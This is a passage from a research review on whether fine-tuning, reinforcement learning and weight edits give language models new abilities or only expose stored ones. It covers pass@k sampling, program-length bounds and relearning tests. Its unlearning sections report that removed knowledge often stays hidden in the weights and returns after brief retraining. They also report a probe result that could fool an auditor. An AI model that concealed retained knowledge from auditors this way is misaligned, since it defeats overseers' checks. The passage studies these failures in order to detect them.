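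Removing weights can bring back an ability a model already had stored, as deleting a few neurons did in Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models. It might also add a new ability, because the choice of which weights to remove can carry information, like the pattern of holes in a punched card. The compressed list of deletions for Llama 3 8B takes up 8.4 megabytes, about as much as a dozen novels in plain text. The list may contain far less useful information than that, but its size alone doesn't rule out a new ability.

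Lu and colleagues believe that deletion adds capabilities. With 128 attempts per problem, the trained Llama 8B solved 99.6% and the original 95.3%, while the trained Qwen 7B solved 80.1% and the original 74.0%. Some of the first-attempt gains are probably less impressive than they look, though. The Llama models had already gone through instruction tuning, and the smallest one scored 1.2% on grade-school maths, probably because it mostly failed to give its answers in the required format.

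### Random changes to every weight

Gan and Isola instead added a little random noise to all the weights of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger the model, the larger the share of noisy copies that did better than the original on a given task. Across tests in maths, programming, story writing and chemistry, noise that helped with one task tended to hurt performance on others.

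They turned this into a training method that uses no gradients. It makes several thousand noisy copies of the model, keeps the 50 that score best on training problems, and takes a majority vote of their answers. In most settings, this matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute. Part of that success comes from the vote, since the standard methods also improve when they vote over 50 answers. The method scored close to zero on models without pretraining and didn't help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters.

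This is better evidence of stored ability than any count of changed weights. A computer can regenerate the noise from its seed numbers, so training contributes only the choice of copies. Choosing 50 out of 3,000 takes about 360 bits, or 45 bytes. With that choice, Qwen2.5 3B scored 86.7% on GSM8K under a strict answer checker. Of that score, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. A method for solving word problems wouldn't fit in 45 bytes, so it must have already been in the model, though the vote probably explains some of the 12.3 points.

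The result covers tasks the model was already fairly good at. Gan and Isola don't settle how far random changes can improve a model beyond its original abilities, and the gains level off as they add more copies.

### A thousand examples

The best-known version of the argument is based on the number of training examples. Zhou and colleagues used a thousand. They chose prompts on varied subjects, mostly taken from community forums or written by hand, but kept the replies in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. Lin and colleagues (2024) used a carefully designed prompt to get a base model to follow instructions without any fine-tuning.

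Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) object in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that these results come from chat, where style counts for a lot. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on maths, programming, instruction following and questions that require several facts, using training sets of increasing size, up to 15,000 examples. Accuracy *P* grew with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law, *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*). With *b* = 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The law can't hold for ever-larger training sets, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

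They also trained Llama 3 8B on Zhou and colleagues' thousand examples and, separately, on a thousand maths examples. The first model scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the second 46.5%. Yet when OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it preferred the first model's 84.4% of the time. Researchers who rely on such preferences could therefore conclude that a thousand general examples are enough, even though the model still gets most GSM8K problems wrong.

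After about 100 examples, further training hardly reduced formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly suggests that much of what chat training changes is stylistic, but reasoning may go deeper.

Raghavendra and colleagues have good evidence against the claim that a handful of examples brings out everything a model can do. Their curves are weaker evidence of where the ability came from, because accuracy would also rise gradually with more examples if fine-tuning made existing reasoning steps more reliable. They allow that the models may have learned to apply their reasoning more effectively. Even the full set of 7,500 maths examples contains very little information compared with the pretraining data.

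### The length of the shortest program

It is hard to say whether a thousand examples are more or less than a rank-1 adapter or a good prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make them comparable by turning each into a computer program and measuring its length in bits. They define a task *T* by its possible inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is

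*C*(*T*_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on *T*.

The conditional complexity, *C*(*T*_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program that can use a model with weights θ, not counting the model's size. The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

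All the programs are Python scripts. Standard software libraries don't count towards their length, and neither does the work of finding a good script. For the data approach, the script contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and answers the test questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress the examples with the model itself, so text the model predicts well takes up fewer bits. For the adapter approach, the script contains the trained LoRA weights, and for the prompt approach, it contains a compressed prompt.

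Without a script, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 545-byte script raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte script raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a 499-byte script raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. Among the shortest scripts, those using prompts gave the best results. Training examples worked best at medium lengths, and adapters worked best in the longest scripts.

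All these lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter script that works may exist, and no algorithm can find the shortest in general. The method can therefore support the hypothesis but can't refute it. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, performance on GSM8K levelled off only with a script of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of the model's own weights at 16 bits each, so the script presumably contains a complete fine-tuned model. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their training data for this task at only about 4 megabytes, so a script that contained the data and repeated the training should be far shorter.

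The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes of added information to reach its best score on GSM8K, and about 3 megabytes on IFEval, a test of following instructions. After post-training, scripts longer than 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved its scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that less than a kilobyte is then enough for high performance. They describe post-training as making what the model learned in pretraining easier to reach.

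Post-training also greatly reduces how much information a user has to supply. With the scripts found so far, the pretrained model needs hundreds of kilobytes or more, while the post-trained model needs almost nothing. Some of the missing information has presumably moved into the weights. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, higher than any script had achieved with the pretrained model. One reason may be that the post-training data included training material for both tests, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge.

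### Multiplication written into the weights

Writing a new ability into a model is a direct way to test whether a small change can hold one. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code did this with two small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. It added attention heads and neurons to existing layers and calculated their weights without gradient training or fitting them to example answers. Each addition has a gate that switches it on only when the prompt has the form of the task.

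One module adds two numbers much as children do at school. Its heads find the matching digits of both numbers, its neurons work out the carry, and the last layer involved outputs the next digit of the sum. For multiplication, the agent could run the models only on numbers of up to six digits. On test problems with numbers of up to 20 digits, at lengths where the original models failed, the finished modules still gave the exact product every time. A LoRA trained on the same practice problems got 1% to 2% of these test problems right.

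Rivadeneira Quintero checked whether the abilities were missing beforehand. In one task, the model reads a series of swaps and must say who ends up with which object. The original Qwen model stayed within five percentage points of chance, even when it reasoned step by step or the prompt explained the algorithm. With the modules, its average accuracy was above 99%. The tests didn't include repeated sampling, but the original model couldn't do the task reliably with any of the prompts.

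In 54 of the 55 sessions that counted, the agent changed none of the original weights. But the modules it added to perform addition contain 11 to 82 million new numbers, or about 2% to 6% of the size of the model, although many of them are zero. That is more than a rank-1 LoRA has for a model several times larger, and far more than 13 parameters. The experiment shows that a modest number of new weights can hold a new ability, but not that the smallest changes seen in fine-tuning can.

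There are other reasons for caution. The agent wrote most of the modules using a manual of designs that had already worked, and the modules respond only to a particular form of prompt. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who hasn't yet released the code. Most importantly, a handwritten module shows what weights can hold, but gradient training might never find such a module.

The LoRA used for comparison is more informative about ordinary fine-tuning. It failed at long multiplication, but it raised Qwen's accuracy on the swapping task from about chance to 100% with three objects, 86% with five and 81% with seven. A small trained adapter can evidently give a model an ability that none of the tested prompts brought out, at least for one fixed form of the task. An edit of similar or smaller size can also merely uncover an existing skill. Rivadeneira Quintero mentions work by Takehi and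 colleagues, who removed a fault in a reasoning model with a rank-one edit and think such edits uncover skills rather than add them.

### Small changes and simple tasks

The difference between *C*(*T*_δ) and *C*(*T*_δ | θ) shows when a small change is evidence of a stored ability. Long multiplication takes a few lines of code, with or without a language model. A small change can hold the whole method, so we can't infer from its size whether the model already had the method. But French vocabulary and grammar can't fit into 499 bytes, so when a script of that length produces good translations, the French must come from the model.

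Maths word problems are an intermediate case. Understanding a question about apples and train tickets takes a great deal of knowledge, which a small adapter can't supply. But the adapter could supply a short procedure that the model lacked, such as a way of checking each step. The gain would then come from both the model's existing knowledge and the new procedure. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't measure how much of the information was already in the model, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves the task without the model.

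Reinforcement learning is especially hard to judge by counting bits, because task complexity doesn't limit how long a program may run. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, though it would take far too long to finish. Similarly, reinforcement learning may need little more than some problems, an answer checker and a lot of computing time. Its result would then have a short description even if the base model had no practical way of producing it.

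## Repeated sampling from base and trained models

Researchers can test what a base model can do in practice by letting it try each problem hundreds of times, then doing the same with its RL-trained version. If the base model eventually solves every problem the trained one solves, reinforcement learning has made the model more reliable but hasn't enabled it to solve new problems. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the base models started behind but solved more problems than the trained models when given enough attempts. Later experiments have found exceptions, though some are weaker evidence of new abilities than they first appear.

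### Estimating pass@k

The formula for pass@k needs the true success rate, which researchers have to estimate from samples. If they put the observed rate into the formula, their estimates are too low on average. With a true rate of 1% and 100 samples, about 37% of experiments would have no successes, giving a pass@100 estimate of zero. The average estimate would be 47%, although the true value is 63%.

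The usual estimator, which comes from work on code generation, avoids this bias. Researchers draw *n* samples, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the correct ones, *c*. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of *k* samples contains at least one correct answer:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%. A benchmark's score is the average pass@*k* over its problems.

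If training only improved reliability, the trained model scores higher at small *k* and the base model closes the gap as *k* grows. If training let the model solve new problems, some of the gap should remain however large *k* becomes. The base model can also end up ahead, which means training has made some problems harder to solve, as in the earlier example of a model that almost stopped using diagrams.

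### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on maths, programming and visual reasoning. For maths, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR without any SFT first. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. The models made up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

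The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tested two models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero 7B and DAPO 32B. These led their base models by up to nearly 30 points at first, but lost that lead as the number of attempts increased.

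The curves looked much the same for programming and visual reasoning. Lucky guesses can hardly explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test to count as correct. However, the "before" models that Yue and colleagues used in these two areas had already been post-trained. One of them, the starting point for DeepCoder 14B, had been trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. These comparisons show what reinforcement learning adds to a fine-tuned model, which may differ from what it adds to a base model.

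On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. On Minerva, training increased the number of problems that a 7B model almost always solved, but also the number it never solved. The number of problems no longer solved grew as training continued. In one run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

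Yue and colleagues then looked for settings that would prevent the losses. Switching between six reinforcement learning algorithms made little difference. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly. Training also makes a model's answers less varied, so they raised the trained model's sampling temperature, making unlikely tokens more common. Even when its answers were as varied as the base model's, the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model did.

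Adding a weak KL penalty left first-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. The reweighting formula predicts no such drop, so real training evidently ends up far from its optimum.

### Did the base model already have the solutions?

Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that all the reasoning paths the trained models use already exist in the base models. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each next token of a text. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most likely solutions.

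Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model would choose one of them only once in 10,000 attempts. That token raises the solution's perplexity by less than 1%, yet the base model would almost never produce it. The overlap in solved problems is better evidence because it shows that the base model does take such steps on most of the problems tested.

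Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek fine-tuned on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. It solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns, whereas current RLVR remains limited to what the base model can already do.

The result is good evidence that fine-tuning can extend a 7B model's abilities. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method because, as Li and Liu noted, the distilled model learned from a much stronger model's solutions, while the RLVR model had only its own attempts. R1 was itself trained partly with reinforcement learning, so some of what the distilled model learned from it may have come from that training.

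### Better answers from sampling alone

Pass@k relies on an answer checker to find the correct attempt. If a base model could find its good answers without one, that would be much stronger evidence that reinforcement learning mainly improves access to them. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reports that a better way of sampling from a base model, with no training or outside signal, matches and sometimes beats a leading reinforcement learning algorithm when each gives a single answer.

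They sample from the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to one. This makes likely responses even more likely. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, explains that the power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many mediocre ones.

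Suppose a model can open a solution in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40% and only one continuation. The second has a probability of 60% and six equally likely continuations, so each of those full solutions has a probability of 10%. Power sampling with α = 4 raises the probability of each full solution to the fourth power. The first opening then gets a weight of 0.4⁴, or 0.0256, and the second gets 6 × 0.1⁴, or 0.0006, so power sampling chooses the first about 98% of the time. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to favour likely text, adjusts probabilities one token at a time. At the equivalent setting, it would give the openings weights of 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴ and choose the first only 16% of the time.

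Exact power sampling isn't feasible, because it would require adding up the weights of all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting part of a response. They usually keep a new version if the base model gives it a higher probability and usually drop it otherwise. This takes a lot of extra computation for each answer.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) later applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems, with less success. It used α = 4 and 16 blocks of text per response, and revised each block in ten steps.

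| First-attempt accuracy | Most likely token every time | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Power sampling beat ordinary sampling only on the 2025 problems, and there it did about as well as choosing the most likely token each time. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text may produce more of it. At least for this model and these problems, the base model's probabilities poorly predict which of its answers are right.

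### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Counting a problem as solved whenever the final number is right inflates scores at large values of *k*. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. The trained model's answers are less varied, so lucky guesses could favour the base model at the values of *k* where the curves cross.

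Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They conclude that RLVR promotes correct reasoning even though its reward depends only on the answer, and that this reconciles the conflicting earlier findings.

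This is plausible, since faulty steps lead to wrong answers more often than sound ones do. GRPO suppressed invalid steps for the same reason in the rewriting game that Abdulsalam and colleagues studied. However, sounder reasoning could be only an improvement in reliability. To show greater reach, the trained model would have to use sound reasoning to solve problems that the base model never solves that way.

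Yue and colleagues had already checked some solutions by hand, focusing on problems with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case, the base model had correct reasoning for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain most of the base models' successes on these problems, but the AIME sample is too small to show whether they account for the difference between the curves.

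### Longer runs and a little help from a teacher

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. ProRL (2025) makes the best-known claim that it can. Its method resets the reference model during training, which can let small gains add up. But more training doesn't help by itself, and in Yue and colleagues' run it lowered pass@256.

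In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to make reinforcement learning work on problems that a model almost never solves, where GRPO usually has no correct answers to reward. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what it could solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to these, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times. The table gives pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

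| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

The curriculum raised pass@256 for all five models, by 9.8 points on average. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average by 0.5 points, but its effects ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 14. Qwen3 8B gained without a teacher, so reinforcement learning doesn't always cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

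It is less clear how much SFT and reinforcement learning each contributed to the curriculum's gains. Each model saw 60 to 103 worked solutions in total, far fewer than in ordinary distillation, but these still came from outside the model. Cai and colleagues don't report results for the worked solutions alone or for the same curriculum without a teacher. Their experiment does show that combining SFT and reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve in practice.

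Some of the scores also look odd. The DeepSeek model had already learned to reason from a stronger model, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on its first attempt before training. A tight limit on answer length or a problem with the answer format probably held it back, so some of its improvement may come from finishing its answers properly. The paper's tables also disagree on Qwen2.5 7B's first-attempt MATH500 score after the curriculum. One gives 63.9%, while the other gives 46.1% and lists 63.9% as the score for two attempts. The pass@256 scores in the two tables agree.

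A model that fails a problem in all 256 attempts may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If training raised the success rate from 0.1% to 2%, pass@256 would rise from 23% to 99%. Most people would call that a large improvement in reliability, but in this test it would usually look like a new ability.

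### Two attempts against sixteen

*KARL* (2026) describes search agents that the AI company Databricks trained from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that had already gone through post-training. The agents search collections of documents in several steps before they answer. One version learned to write reports from biomedical papers. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its best score from two attempts was higher than the original model's best score from sixteen.

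Databricks used max@k, the average of the best score among *k* attempts, because a report can be partly right. Max@k rose at every value of *k* in each round. Databricks concludes that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Comparing two attempts with sixteen can't establish this. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 40%, the trained model solves it within two attempts 64% of the time, and the original model solves it within sixteen attempts 56% of the time. The trained model does better in this comparison even though the original would solve the problem 99% of the time with 100 attempts. Yue and colleagues' curves often crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so sixteen may be too few to see whether these curves would cross too.

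Databricks has better evidence from another version of the model, trained to find a person or thing that fits several clues. The original model tried each training question 16 times, and the company trained it only on the questions it solved in some attempts but not all. This clearly helped with other questions, since 37.2% of those the original model had never solved became at least partly solvable. None of the questions it had always solved became unsolvable.

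Even so, a question with no success in 16 attempts could have a true success rate of up to 17%. Some of these questions would have left the unsolved group if the original model had tried them another 16 times. A second set of attempts by the original model would show how many, but the paper doesn't report one.

Distillation may extend what a model can do mainly on tasks like those in the demonstrations. In *KARL*, Databricks fine-tuned GLM 4.5 Air on solutions from specialised versions of the model. Combining several attempts raised the distilled model's score from 69.1 to 75.3 on the kinds of task it had trained on, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on other kinds. The model trained by reinforcement learning improved with more attempts on both.

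### Questions that take two searches

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measure PASS@(*k*, *T*), the probability that a search agent succeeds in at least one of *k* attempts when each may use up to *T* rounds of search. They vary both numbers because more attempts and more rounds help in different ways. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director, if it doesn't know who the director is, has to look that up before it can search for the nationality. It can't do both in attempts limited to one search, however many it gets.

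Zhai and colleagues used three sets of test questions: 100 questions of this kind, called bridge questions; 100 comparison questions, which need two independent searches; and 100 maths problems without any search. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct by SFT on correct demonstrations of 200 search questions and another by GRPO on the same questions, with a reward for the right answer. They then sampled 64 attempts at each test question. The table gives the results on bridge questions with up to five searches.

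| Attempts | Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 48.9% | 54.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 64.1% | 69.0% |
| 64 | 77% | 73% | 81% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning starts slightly behind and ends four points ahead, the reverse of the pattern in maths. It solved five questions that the starting model never solved and failed one that the starting model solved. The SFT model gained three and lost seven. On maths, which neither fine-tuned model had trained on, the reinforcement learning model gained three problems and lost three.

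A five-to-one split is weak evidence that training had a real effect. If it had none and each of the six changed questions was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. For the SFT model's three-to-seven split, the figure is 34%. Comparing the two trained models directly gives stronger evidence of a difference. The reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, while the SFT model solved one that the other missed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

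These calculations don't account for differences between training runs, and Zhai and colleagues trained each model only once. The score rose from 78% to 81% in the last 150 training steps, which accounts for most of the lead over the starting model. Another run, with an added reward for unusual searches, gained four questions and lost three, though a technical problem ended it early.

A question also counts as solved after a single success in 64 attempts, so the trained model may have succeeded only once on a question the starting model never solved. The starting model's true success rate on that question could still be as high as 4.6%.

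The changes in the model also fit better with strengthening existing abilities than with creating new ones. On all five newly solved questions, the starting model had found the right first document but failed to use it to write a good second search. The trained model used much the same first search and copied the name it needed more directly. It also kept its variety, averaging 45 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the starting model and 15 for the SFT model. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting strategies the model already had.

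They nevertheless call the result an expansion of the capability boundary, which they define as everything a model can solve with unlimited attempts. By that definition, training could hardly expand the boundary, because a language model gives almost every answer a nonzero probability. They measured something closer to accessible support, with a budget of 64 attempts and five searches.

Most of the benefit of searching came from the first two rounds. With 64 attempts, the starting model solved 3% of bridge questions without searching, 67% with one search, 76% with two and 77% with five. The model trained with reinforcement learning followed the same pattern at a slightly higher level, so training apparently taught it to use its searches better rather than to search more. However, the starting model's first-attempt accuracy on comparison questions fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with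 five, even though a proof in the paper implies that more rounds should never hurt, so the limit on rounds may itself affect behaviour.

The starting model, which the paper calls the base, had already gone through instruction tuning. Nobody sampled the pretrained model, so the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning gave the agent abilities that the pretrained model lacked. Instruction tuning might have hidden some of the pretrained model's abilities, and reinforcement learning might have restored them.

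### Memorised problems, missing checkers and untested models

Repeated sampling can show at most that a model almost never solves a problem under one prompt and one set of sampling settings, because a finite number of failed attempts only puts an upper limit on the success rate. Yue and colleagues deliberately left worked examples out of their base models' prompts, and including them might have raised the scores further.

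Successes can be misleading too. Comparison questions often name both possible answers, and Zhai and colleagues' SFT model got 67% of them right within 64 attempts without searching. On bridge questions, where guessing is harder, it got only 20%. A base model may also have seen a benchmark's problems and solutions during pretraining. It might then recall a solution once in several hundred attempts, which the test would not distinguish from reasoning. This risk is especially high for GSM8K and MATH500 because their problems had been public for years. It is lower for Yue and colleagues' programming test, since one of its benchmarks used only problems published from August 2024 to January 2025.

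A rare success is useful only if someone can recognise it. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a base model a thousand times and keep the one program that passes. A student who samples a thousand answers to a maths problem has no such test, and the most common answer will probably be wrong. Training with a checker lets the model give the right answer later, when no checker is available. For that student, the trained model can do something the base model can't, even if the two score the same at pass@1,000.

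Most of this evidence comes from small models. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues models of 7 to 8 billion, and Zhai and colleagues a single 7B model. Databricks tested a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which has 106 billion parameters, but compared it over only 16 attempts. According to Yue and colleagues, an early comparison in DeepSeek's 2024 paper on DeepSeekMath found a similar pattern for one instruction-tuned model on two maths benchmarks. None of the comparisons described here includes the base model behind a leading system from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and outsiders can't run that test without access to those base models.

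## Tests that tell suppressed abilities from erased ones

Repeated sampling is a poor test for an ability that a developer has trained a model not to show. Suppose a model used to give a private person's birthday when asked, but after fine-tuning it answers "I don't know" a thousand times out of a thousand. The fine-tuning may have erased the date from the weights, or the date may still be there, blocked by a small change later in the computation, like the wrappers in Jain and colleagues' letter counters. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but in the second, someone could bring the date back by fine-tuning the model again, perhaps for an unrelated purpose.

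Researchers look for this difference with relearning tests, such as Jain and colleagues' reverse fine-tuning. Most later tests concern *unlearning*, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model for privacy, copyright or safety reasons.

### How to build a relearning test

One test is to retrain the model briefly on some of the lost material and see how much comes back. It is easy to run this test in a way that proves nothing. In an invented example, a model has learned the birthdays of 200 people in a fictional village and the plurals of 200 nouns in a made-up language, where every plural ends in *-ka*. Researchers unlearn both until the model gets almost nothing right. They then retrain it on 20 of the birthdays and 20 of the plurals, and train a control model that never learned either set on the same 40 items.

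| Tested after retraining | Unlearned model | Never-taught control |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 birthdays used in retraining | 100% | 100% |
| The other 180 birthdays | 80% | under 1% |
| The 20 plurals used in retraining | 100% | 100% |
| The other 180 plurals | 96% | 95% |

Only the second row is evidence of stored knowledge. Both models have just seen the 20 retrained items, so their perfect scores there are expected. A model can't work out 180 birthdays from 20 others, so the unlearned model must have kept them. The control learned the plural rule from 20 examples, so the unlearned model could have relearned it the same way. Its plurals came back even more completely than its birthdays, and without the control the last row would look like the strongest evidence in the table.

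One way to summarize the result is to divide the unlearned model's gain on held-out items by the control's gain. Erasure predicts a ratio of about 1. The ratio is about 1 for the plurals but very large for the birthdays. It could also be well below 1, which erasure doesn't predict either, if the unlearned model learned the material more slowly than a model that never had it.

A control model that never saw the material takes minutes to train for a letter counter, but for a large language model someone would have to repeat the pretraining with the material left out. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, call this prohibitively expensive and use invented facts as a stand-in. They compare questions about Harry Potter with questions about the made-up writers in TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark. All ten of their models scored 0% on the TOFU questions, so the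 models certainly don't know the answers, but those questions are about a different subject. They therefore also differ from the Harry Potter questions in other ways, such as how often the model has seen the words in the names.

Most unlearning papers therefore have no never-taught control, and depend on choosing items that can't be guessed from one another.

### Forgotten facts that return together

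In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that were supposed to be gone, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. For facts learned in pretraining, the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. They also warned that many benchmarks make unlearning look more robust than it is, because researchers teach the model the facts by fine-tuning before removing them.

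Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, used the same held-out design on two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions about celebrities, each with three options. After unlearning, they kept only the questions each model now got wrong, so every model started from 0%. They then retrained each model on 10% or 30% of these questions and tested it on the rest. In a separate test, they retrained each unlearned model on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to celebrities. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2, which had answered 92% of the questions correctly before unlearning.

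| Unlearning method | Retrained on 10% | Retrained on 30% | Retrained on unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (makes the right answers less likely) | 68% | 73% | 17% |
| RMU (disturbs activations on the unwanted topic) | 53% | 76% | 14% |
| DPO | 32% | 47% | 15% |
| NPO (a preference method with only negative examples) | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| SSIUU (Yang and colleagues' own method) | 15% | 14% | 13% |

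Guessing alone would score about 33%. The starting score is 0% because it leaves out the questions that the model happened to get right. The scores after retraining are also inflated, because they are the highest that Yang and colleagues saw at any point with any of three learning rates. Gradient ascent and RMU are far enough above 33% that the knowledge must have survived, unless the 10% of questions gave away a pattern in the answers. DPO's 32% is close enough to 33% that it could come from guessing.

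The evidence in the last column is weaker than Yang and colleagues suggest. They say that unrelated retraining brought the knowledge back in most of the models, but no method on Llama scored above the guessing level afterward. On Qwen2.5, the other model, gradient ascent clearly did, at 64%.

SSIUU's 14% is well below the roughly 33% that a model would score if it had lost these facts and guessed anew. The researchers selected questions that the model had answered wrongly, so it may be repeating those wrong answers. It may also still be avoiding the right answers, which would require knowing them.

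### Neurons that work against the answer

Yang and colleagues also looked for the suppression inside the models. They estimate a neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation *h* by the rate at which the answer's probability *P* changes with it:

influence = *h* × ∂*P*/∂*h*.

A neuron with a positive value supports the answer, and one with a negative value suppresses it. If unlearning erased a fact, the neurons that support it should lose influence. If unlearning only hid the fact, those neurons should stay much as they were while others start to suppress it. In their comparison of common methods, the second pattern was stronger. They call the newly suppressing neurons *spurious unlearning neurons*, and SSIUU is an ordinary unlearning method with an added penalty for creating them.

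This product only estimates the effect of changing the neuron, and a more convincing test would patch the neurons and observe the answer. Readings from the middle of the network give better support. Yang and colleagues took a model unlearned with gradient difference, which lowers the probability of the forgotten answers while training on others, and converted its activations into word probabilities layer by layer. Between layers 18 and 27, the right answer was more probable than a random wrong one only about 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the model didn't know the answers. The model could hardly have ranked the right answers so consistently low without some record of which they were. With SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%, which is better evidence of removal than the 14% in the table.

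Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, ran into the same problem with probes. They trained a small model, Pythia-70M, so that a probe could no longer pick out texts the model had memorised. On the last layer, a newly trained probe got 0% right. That probe could still separate the texts perfectly if its labels were swapped, so an auditor who expected a low score would wrongly call the training a success. A successful result would be 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

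### A secret that came back in one step

Rupa and Andy's paper also contains one of the fastest recorded recoveries. They trained a tiny transformer with 0.8 million parameters to complete one secret sentence, edited its weights until it no longer did, and then trained it on the secret again. The secret returned, with a probability above 90%, after one to three training steps, depending on which part of the model they had edited. A probe separated the secret from a control sentence perfectly throughout. They conclude that a secret which returns in one step "was not removed".

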